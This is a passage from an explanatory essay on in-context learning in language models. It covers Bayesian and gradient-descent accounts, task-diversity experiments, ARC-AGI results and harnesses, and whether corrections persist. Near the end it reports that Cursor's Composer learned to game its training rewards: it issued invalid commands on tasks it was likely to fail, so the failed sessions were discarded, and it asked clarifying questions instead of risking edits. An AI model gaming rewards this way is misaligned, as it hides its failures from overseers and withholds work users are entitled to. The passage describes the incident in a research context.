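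If α were 0.5, the probability of "reversed" would reach 0.81 after four examples instead of two, and 0.975 after nine instead of three. These numbers are illustrative, but a similar effect could explain why a real model might need a long prompt to follow a rule that an ideal reasoner would pick up at once.

The researchers also added vectors to the model's activations that pushed it towards a persona, much as a function vector pushes a model towards a task. This changed the starting odds, so the model needed fewer examples. With four numbers fitted for each persona, their formula predicted the model's answers at push strengths they had left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. However, the formula describes averages over many prompts, and the researchers leave open how the network carries out the updating.

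In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue that it isn't. Suppose a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, and a model has to predict the result for patient 51. It could predict this directly, or it could first make up results for other patients, add them to its context and then predict patient 51. The invented results contain no new information, so the average of the second kind of prediction over many runs should match the direct prediction. A Bayesian reasoner who knows that the order of the patients is irrelevant always meets this condition, called the martingale property.

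Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The condition held over short runs of invented data, but over longer runs the predictions drifted in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayes' rule requires. These results seem to rule out the claim that the models exactly follow Bayes' rule on data of this kind.

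A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that order nearly always matters in text, so a model trained on text may reasonably give some probability to order mattering here too. A reasoner with that assumption could fail the test and still be Bayesian. But an account that can explain any result by choosing different starting assumptions doesn't predict much. The Bayesian account seems most useful as an approximate description of how evidence in a prompt adds up, with departures from it measured rather than explained away.

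### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps that reduce its error, a method called gradient descent. Some researchers have proposed that attention can do something equivalent while a model is in use. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to work by Akyürek and colleagues and by von Oswald and colleagues, who studied small transformers on linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relation to data.

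Suppose a learner is fitting a line through the origin, y = w × x, to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). Starting from w = 0, it predicts 0 both times, so its errors are 2 and 4. One step of gradient descent multiplies each error by its x, adds the results and multiplies the sum by a step size, here 0.2. The new w is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the learner now predicts 6 for x = 3.

An attention head can reach the same prediction without computing w. It scores each example by multiplying the example's x by the new x, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. It then multiplies each example's y by its score, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by 0.2, which gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. The two methods do the same multiplications in a different order, so they agree for every new x.

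This elegant result holds only for a simplified form of attention, in which the scores needn't add up to one, and for weights with particular values. Dherin and colleagues describe their own version of the derivation as an existence proof, because it shows that a network can have weights that carry out a step of gradient descent. It doesn't show that a large language model does this when it reads a prompt about film reviews.

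### Context as an implicit change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues then prove something more general. Take one attention layer and the MLP after it, and leave out for now the step that adds each result to the existing vector. Let x be the current token and C the context. A(x) is the attention output without the context, A(C,x) is the output with it, and W is the first weight matrix of the MLP. The context then has exactly the same effect as removing it and adding this matrix to W:

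ΔW = W(A(C,x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and |A(x)|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in A(x), which must not be zero. Multiplying the changed matrix by A(x) shows that the formula works. Since A(x)ᵀA(x) equals |A(x)|², the division cancels it and leaves WA(x) + W(A(C,x) − A(x)), which equals WA(C,x), so the MLP gets the same input either way. Many matrices would achieve this, and ΔW is the smallest.

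Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first favouring "positive" and the second favouring "negative". Let W be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves vectors unchanged. Suppose the attention output for "delightful" is (2, 1) without the two reversed examples and (1, 2) with them. The difference is (−1, 1), and |A(x)|² is 2² + 1² = 5. The formula gives a ΔW with rows (−0.4, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.2), so the changed matrix has rows (0.6, −0.2) and (0.4, 1.2). Multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (1, 2), the same result that W gives with the examples in context.

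The same changed matrix gives the wrong answer for "gloomy". Suppose the output for "gloomy" is (1, 2) without the context and (2, 1) with it. The matrix made for "delightful" turns (1, 2) into (0.2, 2.8), which is even more negative than before, although the reversed rule calls for "positive". "Gloomy" therefore needs its own ΔW. Dherin and colleagues emphasise that the update depends on the current token and note that it would need recomputing for every new token the model generates.

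They call the update implicit because the computer never carries it out. Wearing a two-kilogram coat on a bathroom scale raises the reading as much as turning the dial up by two kilograms would, but the scale's setting stays the same, so the next person without a coat gets an ordinary reading. Similarly, the model returns to its usual labels once the examples are gone.

The equivalence also holds for a network with random weights and for a prompt with no task in it, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show by itself that a model is learning anything. Any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient descent with a suitable choice of loss, so the fact that the successive updates take that form doesn't show learning either. Their experiments provide better evidence. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates reduced the error in much the same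 way as fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. They also checked their formula for full transformer layers in a ten-layer network, where the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

A single matrix can sometimes work for many tokens. In the toy case above, a matrix that swaps the two numbers gives the right result for both "delightful" and "gloomy", and it expresses the reversed rule much better than either separate update. Dherin and colleagues searched for fixed matrices of this kind in a one-layer transformer. When they fitted the matrix to more tokens, it reproduced the effect of the context more accurately on tokens they had left out. Storing such a matrix would actually change the weights, unlike the implicit update.

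### Similar behaviour from different circuits

A network can adjust to its context in more than one way, even on a simple task. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, as in a weather model where tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on whether it is raining today. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities, and the network had to predict the next state from the sequence so far.

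Suppose it is raining now, and sun followed rain six of the eight earlier times in the sequence. A network could count these cases and predict sun with a probability of about 0.75. Or it could work out that the sequence comes from a particular chain in its training and use the stored probability for that chain, which might be 0.7. Identifying a known chain takes less data than counting, but it fails when the chain is new.

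Gibson and colleagues found both methods and traced each to a different circuit. The counting circuit was a form of induction head, which located earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged over what followed them. The identifying circuit combined information from the whole sequence into a task vector, which later parts of the network used to retrieve the stored probabilities. Networks trained on few chains ended up identifying them, while networks trained on very many ended up counting. With an intermediate number of chains, some networks learned to count first, then switched to identifying as training continued and lost the ability to handle new chains.

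Both circuits closely matched a Bayesian predictor, the identifying circuit one that assumes the sequence comes from one of the training chains, and the counting circuit one that allows for any chain of the same general type. So a Bayesian description can fit a network's behaviour well without showing which mechanism produces it, and the mechanism determines how the network responds to something new.

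Models without attention can also adjust to their context. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports tests of state-space models, which update a running summary as they read instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. On some classification tasks, these models also learned the reversal when labels such as "hate" and "non-hate" were swapped in the examples, though transformers gained the most from extra examples.

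Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, went further and simulated networks of chemical reactions. Each network received a list of items, then a query item that resembled one of them, and had to indicate which one. The items set the speeds of the reactions, and the chemicals' final concentrations gave the answer. Training adjusted the settings that link items to reaction speeds. With those settings then fixed, the best networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on types of item that had not appeared in training.

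The whole input acts on every reaction in the mixture, and training arranges these effects so that a different chemical dominates depending on which item matches the query. No part of the mixture compares the query with each item in turn. With two items, a network of two chemicals got only about half the answers right, while three chemicals were enough for the full task. The experiment was a simulation, and matching items is much easier than following a conversation. Still, it shows that a system with fixed settings can use examples it wasn't trained on without being anything like a transformer or anything most people would call a mind.

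### Are "statistical" and "adaptive" rival descriptions?

In the reversed-label calculation, two examples raise the probability of "reversed" from 0.05 to 0.81. This update is a statistical inference, and it also makes the answer fit the context. Someone could call the model either statistical or adaptive and be describing the same calculation.

Statisticians have combined the two ideas for decades. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) review methods in which a model's parameters depend on the case at hand, such as a medical model that treats age differently for different groups of patients. They place in-context learning in the same family. They prove that, under certain conditions, explicitly adjusting a model's parameters and changing a fixed model's output through context are equivalent to the same standard method, which predicts from past cases according to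 how similar their features and context are to those of the new case. The conditions include fixed features and a simple linear output, which real language models don't satisfy, so the proof shows that the two descriptions can coincide exactly but doesn't establish that they do in a chatbot.

The descriptions do conflict if "statistical" means that a model only repeats combinations of words from its training data. Induction heads are good evidence against that claim, since they can continue a random sequence that nobody has ever written.

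For task acquisition, the more useful contrast is between the two circuits that Gibson and colleagues found. Both estimate probabilities and adjust to the sequence in the context. But a network that can only recognise chains from its training will fail on a new one, while a network that counts can predict the new chain from the sequence alone.

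## Can a model take on a task it did not meet in training?

Whether a task is new to a model depends on its training data. The developers of commercial chatbots keep that data secret, and it is so large that even they could not easily list the tasks in it. The clearest evidence therefore comes from small networks that researchers train from scratch on tasks they chose.

### Training on more and more tasks

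*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers on a family of closely related prediction tasks. Each task is like predicting house prices in a different town. Every house has eight measurements, such as floor area and age, and its price is a weighted sum of the eight plus some random variation. The weights differ from town to town. A network sees up to 16 houses from a town and predicts each price from the houses before it. The researchers used random numbers instead of houses, but the mathematics is the same.

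They raised the number of training tasks in powers of two, up to 2²⁰ (about a million), while keeping total training at 128 million sequences. They then tested each network on new data from its training tasks and on new tasks.

A simpler case shows the behaviour the experiment tested for. Suppose each house has only one measurement, x, and training covered just two towns, where prices are 1 × x and 3 × x. In a new town the price is 1.9 × x, and the first two houses are (1, 1.9) and (2, 3.8). A memorising predictor treats the new town as one of the two old ones and weights each by how well it fits these houses. The squared errors add up to 4.05 for a multiplier of 1 and 6.05 for a multiplier of 3. With as much random variation as in the experiment, this makes the first town e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the second. The averaged multiplier is 1.04, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3.1,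 but the right answer is 5.7. Seeing more houses from the new town would only make the predictor more certain that the multiplier is 1.

Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, allows for any multiplier but leans slightly towards small ones. It multiplies each x by its price and adds the results, which gives 1 × 1.9 + 2 × 3.8 = 9.5. It then divides this by the sum of the squared x's plus the variance of the noise:

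multiplier = 9.5 / (5 + 0.25) = 1.81

The prediction for x = 3 is now 5.4, which is close to the truth even though no training town was like this one.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor. They did as well as possible on their training tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, their predictions moved closer to ridge regression's. At 32,768 tasks, their error on new tasks was about as low as ridge regression's, the lowest any method can achieve on this data.

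Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks because more training on the same tasks moved the networks closer to ridge regression above that point and further from ridge regression just below it. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. The threshold only roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of measurements, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. The range of possible tasks grows far faster than that, so the networks can't have succeeded just by remembering a task similar to each new one. To test whether the networks were simply remembering their tasks imprecisely, the researchers also built a memorising predictor with deliberately blurred memories. The networks still did better than this predictor on new tasks.

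It is surprising that the networks generalised to new tasks, because training rewarded memorising. A network that treated every sequence as coming from a training task would have had the lowest possible training loss, and the networks that generalised had a higher loss. This result counts against the idea that a model can only select among the tasks in its training. The term "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title has a narrow meaning, because ridge regression is itself a Bayesian method, with a starting assumption that covers every possible task instead of only the ones in training.

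Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a similar transition mathematically. They used a simplified form of attention for which they could calculate the error exactly in the limit of very large inputs. When trained on few tasks, their model did well on those tasks but badly on new ones, and when trained on many, it did well on both. In experiments with ordinary transformers, the number of tasks needed grew with the size of the input as the theory predicted.

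All the new tasks in these experiments belonged to the same family as the old ones. A network's ability to predict house prices in a new town is not evidence that it could learn to sort words or play a game. Even within regression, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) that transformers handled mild differences between training and test data but performed worse when the differences were severe.

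### Why networks memorise or generalise

Networks sometimes learn strategies other than memorising, even when memorising gives the lower training loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*) explain this as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts and how complicated it is. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task, and on sequences of coloured balls drawn from urns. In the urn task, a network could either identify which of its training urns the balls came from or predict from the number of each colour drawn so far.

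Memorising, unlike counting, gets more complicated with every urn. Suppose, purely for illustration, that counting has a complexity of 100 units, memorising has a complexity of 10 units per urn, and memorising produces one unit less prediction error than counting for every thousand training sequences. With 50 urns, memorising is 400 units more complex than counting, so its lower error outweighs the added complexity only after 400,000 sequences. With 100 urns, it is 900 units more complex and needs at least 900,000 sequences. In practice it would need more, because a long list of urns covers most of the possible mixtures and memorising it gives less of an advantage.

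This explains what happened when Wurgaft and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the length of training. The transformers memorised when there were few tasks and generalised when there were many. With an intermediate number, they generalised at first and then lost the ability as training continued, much as some of the Markov-chain networks in the previous section learned to count and later stopped. The time before the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as the theory predicted. Using three fitted numbers and no information about the weights, the theory also predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions left out of the fitting.

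On this account, a network above the threshold might go back to memorising if training lasted long enough. Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of that when they trained their smaller networks four times as long, but that may not have been long enough.

### Is in-context learning just recall?

Researchers first tried to separate learning from recall in large language models by changing the examples in a prompt. In 2022, Min and colleagues gave examples random labels and found that accuracy often fell only slightly, which suggested that the examples mostly showed the model what kind of answer to give. The flipped-label work of 2023, described earlier, showed that larger models did respond to the pairing of texts and labels. These results, now mainly of historical interest, showed that models use examples for more than one purpose, but they couldn't show how much of a correct answer came from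 memory.

Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, measured recall directly. They gave GPT-4 the first part of items from well-known test datasets and asked it to complete each one exactly as it appeared in the dataset. Given "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", GPT-4 correctly supplied the item's second sentence, "Pete is very successful". They ran the test with no examples in the prompt, then with up to 200 other items from the same dataset.

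| Examples in the prompt | Items GPT-4 reproduced exactly or nearly so |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% to 16.5%, depending on the dataset |
| 25 or 50 | 18% to 63.5% |
| 100 or 200 | 24% to 75% |

So examples can work as reminders. Most of this effect came from the example texts, with or without their labels. When examples improved GPT-4's performance on the datasets' tasks, the improvement was strongly correlated with how much of the data it could reproduce, and it did better on the items it had memorised. This is a good reason to distrust claims of new skills that are based on old public datasets. The results can't show that examples only ever work as reminders, because Golchin and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that were in the training data.

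In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), Niu, Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by building tasks out of random tokens. In one task, the prompt pairs "40 ids node" with "ids" and "Tim crane yes" with "crane", and the model has to answer "total mark Yolk" with the middle token, "mark". These sequences are very unlikely to appear on any website. The researchers tested Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public, and found that the models could follow such patterns.

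However, the models did worse when the tokens were rare in ordinary text. A program that carried out a rule such as "give the middle token" would do equally well with common and rare tokens. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but is not the execution of an independent symbolic algorithm. Word frequency had a similar effect on GPT-4's work with ciphers. The models were applying something general, but how well they applied it depended on the particular tokens or words.

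### A stricter test of learning

Learning theorists have a formal definition of learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Roughly, a system has learned a task if, after enough examples, it will very probably make few errors on new cases. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that in-context learning fits this definition, because the definition doesn't require a learner to store what it has learned in any particular way, such as by changing its weights.

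He then tested how well four models, including GPT-4o, meet it on nine tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks used artificial alphabets so that the models had to work from the examples rather than from what they had learned about words. In one task, the model had to decide whether a string of ones and zeros contained an even number of zeros. In others, it had to check a route through a maze or add up the purchases from a vending machine.

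The models improved with examples, but their average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people often associate with in-context learning. With enough examples, instructions made of random words worked nearly as well as meaningful ones. Average accuracy differed by as much as 31% between closely related tasks. Simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on half of the tasks.

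The most important weakness was that accuracy fell as the test cases differed more from the examples in the prompt, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust kind. His standard is demanding, because PAC learning usually tests a learner on the same sort of data it learned from, while his version also requires success on different data. Many systems that everyone agrees have learned something would struggle to meet it. He also left out reasoning models, which can check a long string one symbol at a time, so his results are weak evidence about the best current models.

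### The same model can copy or do the task

Suppose a prompt contains three solved arithmetic problems, "8 − 7 = 1", "1 + 1 = 2" and "192 − 189 = 3", then ends with "68 − 60 =". A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, while one that continues the sequence 1, 2, 3 answers 4.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues gave prompts like this to copies of the open model OLMo3 that its developers had saved during pre-training. The version with 32 billion weights scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The researchers call these sudden changes mode-hopping. The hops occur between successive saved copies, so a user of a finished model wouldn't see it hop from one message to the next.

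The same thing happened on several other tests. In a test with flipped labels for film reviews, smaller models consistently kept to the labels' usual meanings, while larger ones often followed the examples but sometimes stopped doing so. Accuracy on ordinary tests was stable over the same period. A single further training step barely changed the results, and averaging the weights of five successive versions reduced the switching but did not remove it.

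Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow procedures compete for limited space in the network, and that the data in each stretch of training can determine which prevail. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that larger models switch between them less on easy tasks. The models here switched back and forth, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues describe a single switch.

The researchers call the two kinds of behaviour "parrot" and "intelligence", which exaggerates the contrast. The sequence 1, 2, 3 is in the prompt, so a model that continues it is still reading the examples, though poorly. But the result does make it hard to settle whether a model is a parrot, because two versions of OLMo3 saved close together in time would support opposite sides of the argument.

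Earlier examples can also make it harder for a model to adapt to new ones. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two types of function, one based on the inputs and the other on their squares. In testing, they switched from one type to the other partway through a sequence, which never happened in training. The more examples of the first type a network saw before the switch, the worse it predicted the second. Further examples of the second type helped, but each helped less than the one before. A model may therefore be able to do two tasks but be slow to switch between them.

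### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

The random-token tasks are new but very simple. For harder tests, many researchers use the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill at almost anything. For example, a chess program can beat every human player but be unable to play draughts.

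*PotARCin* (2026) explains that in the ARC-AGI tests, the "skill" is the rule behind a puzzle and the "experience" is the handful of examples that come with it. Acquiring a skill in this sense is close to task acquisition, and the system doesn't have to remember the rule afterwards.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first version, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For instance, the second grid in each pair might be a copy of the first with every enclosed area filled in. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solving it should require only basic ideas about objects and geometry. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but often requires several rules at once, or rules that apply differently depending on something else in the grid. People take about five minutes to solve a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in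 the first version. Both tests measure efficiency indirectly, by giving every solver the same few examples and checking whether the answer is right.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, measures it more directly. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid, 110 of them private. A player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to try actions, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and then win, over a series of increasingly difficult levels. In an earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation said it hoped that counting actions would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

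The score for a level is the human number of actions divided by the model's number, squared. If a good human player needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels, with twice the human number of actions on each, gets 25% of 6/15, which is 10%. A model that finished every level with five times the human number of actions would score only 4%, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model learned nothing about the game.

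Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The score also doesn't account for the vast amount of text the model was trained on. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system uses its experience of a new game, which is only part of what Chollet's definition covers.

### The scores so far

The table gives a selection of results. The test sets and conditions varied, so small differences mean little.

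| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner, a search through hand-written rules | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Competition entry using test-time training | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | May 2025 | o3, a reasoning model (medium setting) | 53.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 (medium setting) | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner, with 4 billion weights | 24% |
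| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard harness | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5% on that test as noise, so o3 essentially failed it, despite solving more than half the puzzles on an earlier test in the same format. This seems to be evidence against the idea that o3 had acquired a general ability to find rules, although the newer puzzles were also much harder for people. According to *PotARCin*, reasoning models had come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1 by September 2026.

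Weights normally stay fixed during use, but test-time training, which produced the 2024 result, briefly trains the system on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. Reasoning models get a similar benefit without changing their weights, by writing out and testing possible rules. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that base models, which answer without such reasoning, still do poorly even on the first version of the test. If so, the extra computation during use matters a great deal, and tests that allow only quick answers will underestimate what current systems can take on.

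A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require a general-purpose system either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes one purpose-built network with only 7 million weights that scored 45%, and another with 76,000 weights that scored between 20% and 34%. Both are efficient puzzle solvers, but they can't take on unrelated tasks such as planning a holiday. The benchmark measures whether a system can find the rules of unfamiliar puzzles, not how far that ability extends beyond puzzles.

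### Did the model adapt, or the system around it?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same model run in different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game state to the model, carries out the action the model chooses, and sets what the model's context will contain on the next turn.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work.

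Changing the harness affected the score more than extra reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off. It scored 34 points lower in the Standard harness, even with reasoning at the highest setting. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On games solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

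OpenAI had made a similar argument about an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining its reasoning and condensing its history allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to finish all six levels of one game. No leading model had got past the first level of that game in the official test. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score. But a model that loses most of its reasoning after every move is at a disadvantage in a game that requires it to build on what it has discovered, and few people would want to use a model that way.

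A harness can also contribute knowledge. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, and then tested the results on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one designed at Duke University. In another game it scored 0.0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses were not a useful way to measure progress towards general intelligence, because their success on games that the designers knew did not carry over to others. It excluded them from its official leaderboard at release.

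The Provider Adapter seems different, because it supplies better memory rather than strategies for particular games, and Astra did well with it across nearly the whole test. The agent system improved from one move to the next as the contents of its memory changed, but the ability to use that memory was in the model's fixed weights. It would therefore be wrong to credit either the harness or the bare model alone.

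Comparisons between models should therefore use the same harness. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, and since the harness was the same, it has to come from the model.

### What ARC Prize concludes

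In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models were good only in areas that their training covered well and where a program could check their answers, whereas human reasoning was not tied to knowledge of a particular field. It also judged that machines were still far from adapting highly efficiently. Six months later, Astra's results made that judgement look too pessimistic, at least for games of this kind.

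ARC Prize now reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This presumably refers to runs with the Provider Adapter, since it would be hard to reconcile with a score of 62.7%. ARC Prize also reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. That is much closer to working out a new task than to recalling an old one, although writing down rules doesn't prove that the model followed them when choosing its moves.

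On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model a "meaningful step change", both in solving unfamiliar environments and in how efficiently it learns to solve them. A company is unlikely to publish reservations about its model on a launch page, but Kamradt's statement agrees with ARC Prize's own account. ARC Prize has not claimed that Astra is artificial general intelligence. It defines that as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and 135 grid games are a small sample of human skills.

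### Does practice explain the gains?

ARC Prize believes that practice on similar puzzles inflated the scores on its first two tests. A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Millions of repetitions could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that little in the private test would be unfamiliar. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning on a puzzle, correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, so the test's colour code must have been in the model's training data.

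That shows familiarity with the format, but not how much the familiarity helped. It also doesn't show that anyone deliberately trained on the test, since ARC-AGI puzzles are widely available online.

The designers made ARC-AGI-3 harder to practise for. The 25 public games are easier than the private ones and work differently. The designers also required each game to be unlike the others, which they checked by asking whether one short program could solve two of them. A developer could still generate thousands of other small games with hidden rules, and outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data to find out whether OpenAI did. Practice on similar games could explain some of the rise in score from Sol to Astra, but not the gap between Astra's two scores, because both came from the same trained model.

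If Astra did practise on thousands of similar games, that would weaken the case that it can adapt to anything, but it wouldn't show that it failed to learn the new games. The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained had practised on more than 16,000 regression tasks, and that practice enabled them to solve new ones. People who have played a lot of video games also pick up the next one faster. A system that has learned how to approach a family of tasks still has to find out what a new one requires, and it can learn that only from the examples or the game itself.

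How much credit the system deserves depends on how wide the family is. Working out eight new multipliers is a small step beyond training, much smaller than working out the goal of an unfamiliar game. Tasks that look nothing like grid games and were invented after a model's training ended would give more convincing evidence. Testing whether a system can use a rule in more than one way would also help. *PotARCin* examines this for ARC-AGI-1, where a solver normally has to produce only one output grid. Someone who understands that every enclosed area gets filled in should also be able to spot a grid where one was missed.

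## Does anything a model learns in use last?

Suppose an office manager asks a chatbot to chart her company's first-quarter sales, and it charts January to March. She explains that the company's financial year starts in April, and the chatbot redraws the chart for April to June. Whether she has to explain this again next week depends more on what the developer has built around the model than on the model itself.

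### One correction in four arrangements

| Arrangement | What persists | Where it is stored | What it can improve later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single chat | The correction itself, until the chat ends | The context | Other answers in the same chat |
| An agent system that writes notes and rereads them | A short note | A file or database outside the model | Any later task for which the system loads the note |
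| Periodic retraining on logged conversations | A tiny effect, mixed with those of many other conversations | The weights of the next version, which all users share | General habits, such as asking when a company's year starts |
| A model whose weights change in use | An adjustment to the weights | A private copy of some or all of the weights | In principle, anything the model does for this user |

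Within a single chat, the correction can work very well. If the manager asks when the third quarter ends, the model can answer 31 December, even though she never told it that date. In a new chat the next morning, the model again treats January to March as the first quarter.

Context works well partly because a model stores it in far more detail than its training text. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the host, Dwarkesh Patel, gives figures for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Its weights hold about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text, while each token in the context adds about 320 kilobytes of stored activations, roughly 35 million times as much. His guest, Andrej Karpathy, calls what the weights hold a "hazy recollection" and compares the context to working memory. He says a model can often answer questions about a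 book roughly correctly from its weights, but does much better with the chapter in its context.

Praise or criticism in a chat doesn't change the model's weights, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* argues that this protects the model for now. If every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily make it racist, and enough well-meaning users could make it lose its original training.

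### Notes

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, describes several ways products carry information from one chat to the next. Some products summarise past chats in a profile of the user and put it at the start of each new context. Coding agents load a file of instructions about the project. Agent systems can condense a long history, as the Provider Adapter harness did in ARC-AGI-3.

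How much a note helps depends on its wording. With "She wanted April to June", the system will get the same chart right next time, but with "The company's financial year starts in April", it will also get the budget, the deadlines and next year's forecast right. The system then has to find the note when it's relevant, which gets harder as notes accumulate because they can't all fit in the context.

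### Retraining on what users do

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has shortened the periodic retraining of its coding model, Composer, to a cycle of about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which the company published in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns users' reactions, such as whether they keep the model's edits, into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it.

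In the company's own comparison of versions, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but they come from real use. Composer also learned two unwanted habits. The training program originally threw out any session with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers had to change the rewards both times.

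Each version's weights stay fixed while it is in service, so this is very fast retraining rather than a model that changes as it works. The retraining also wouldn't help the office manager much. The rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches, and most other users in a batch may have financial years that start in January. Training on them all together could teach a model to ask when the financial year starts, but not to assume April for her and January for them. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

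### Why new learning damages old

Training a private copy of the model on her correction might make the correction last, but training a network on something new can ruin what it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

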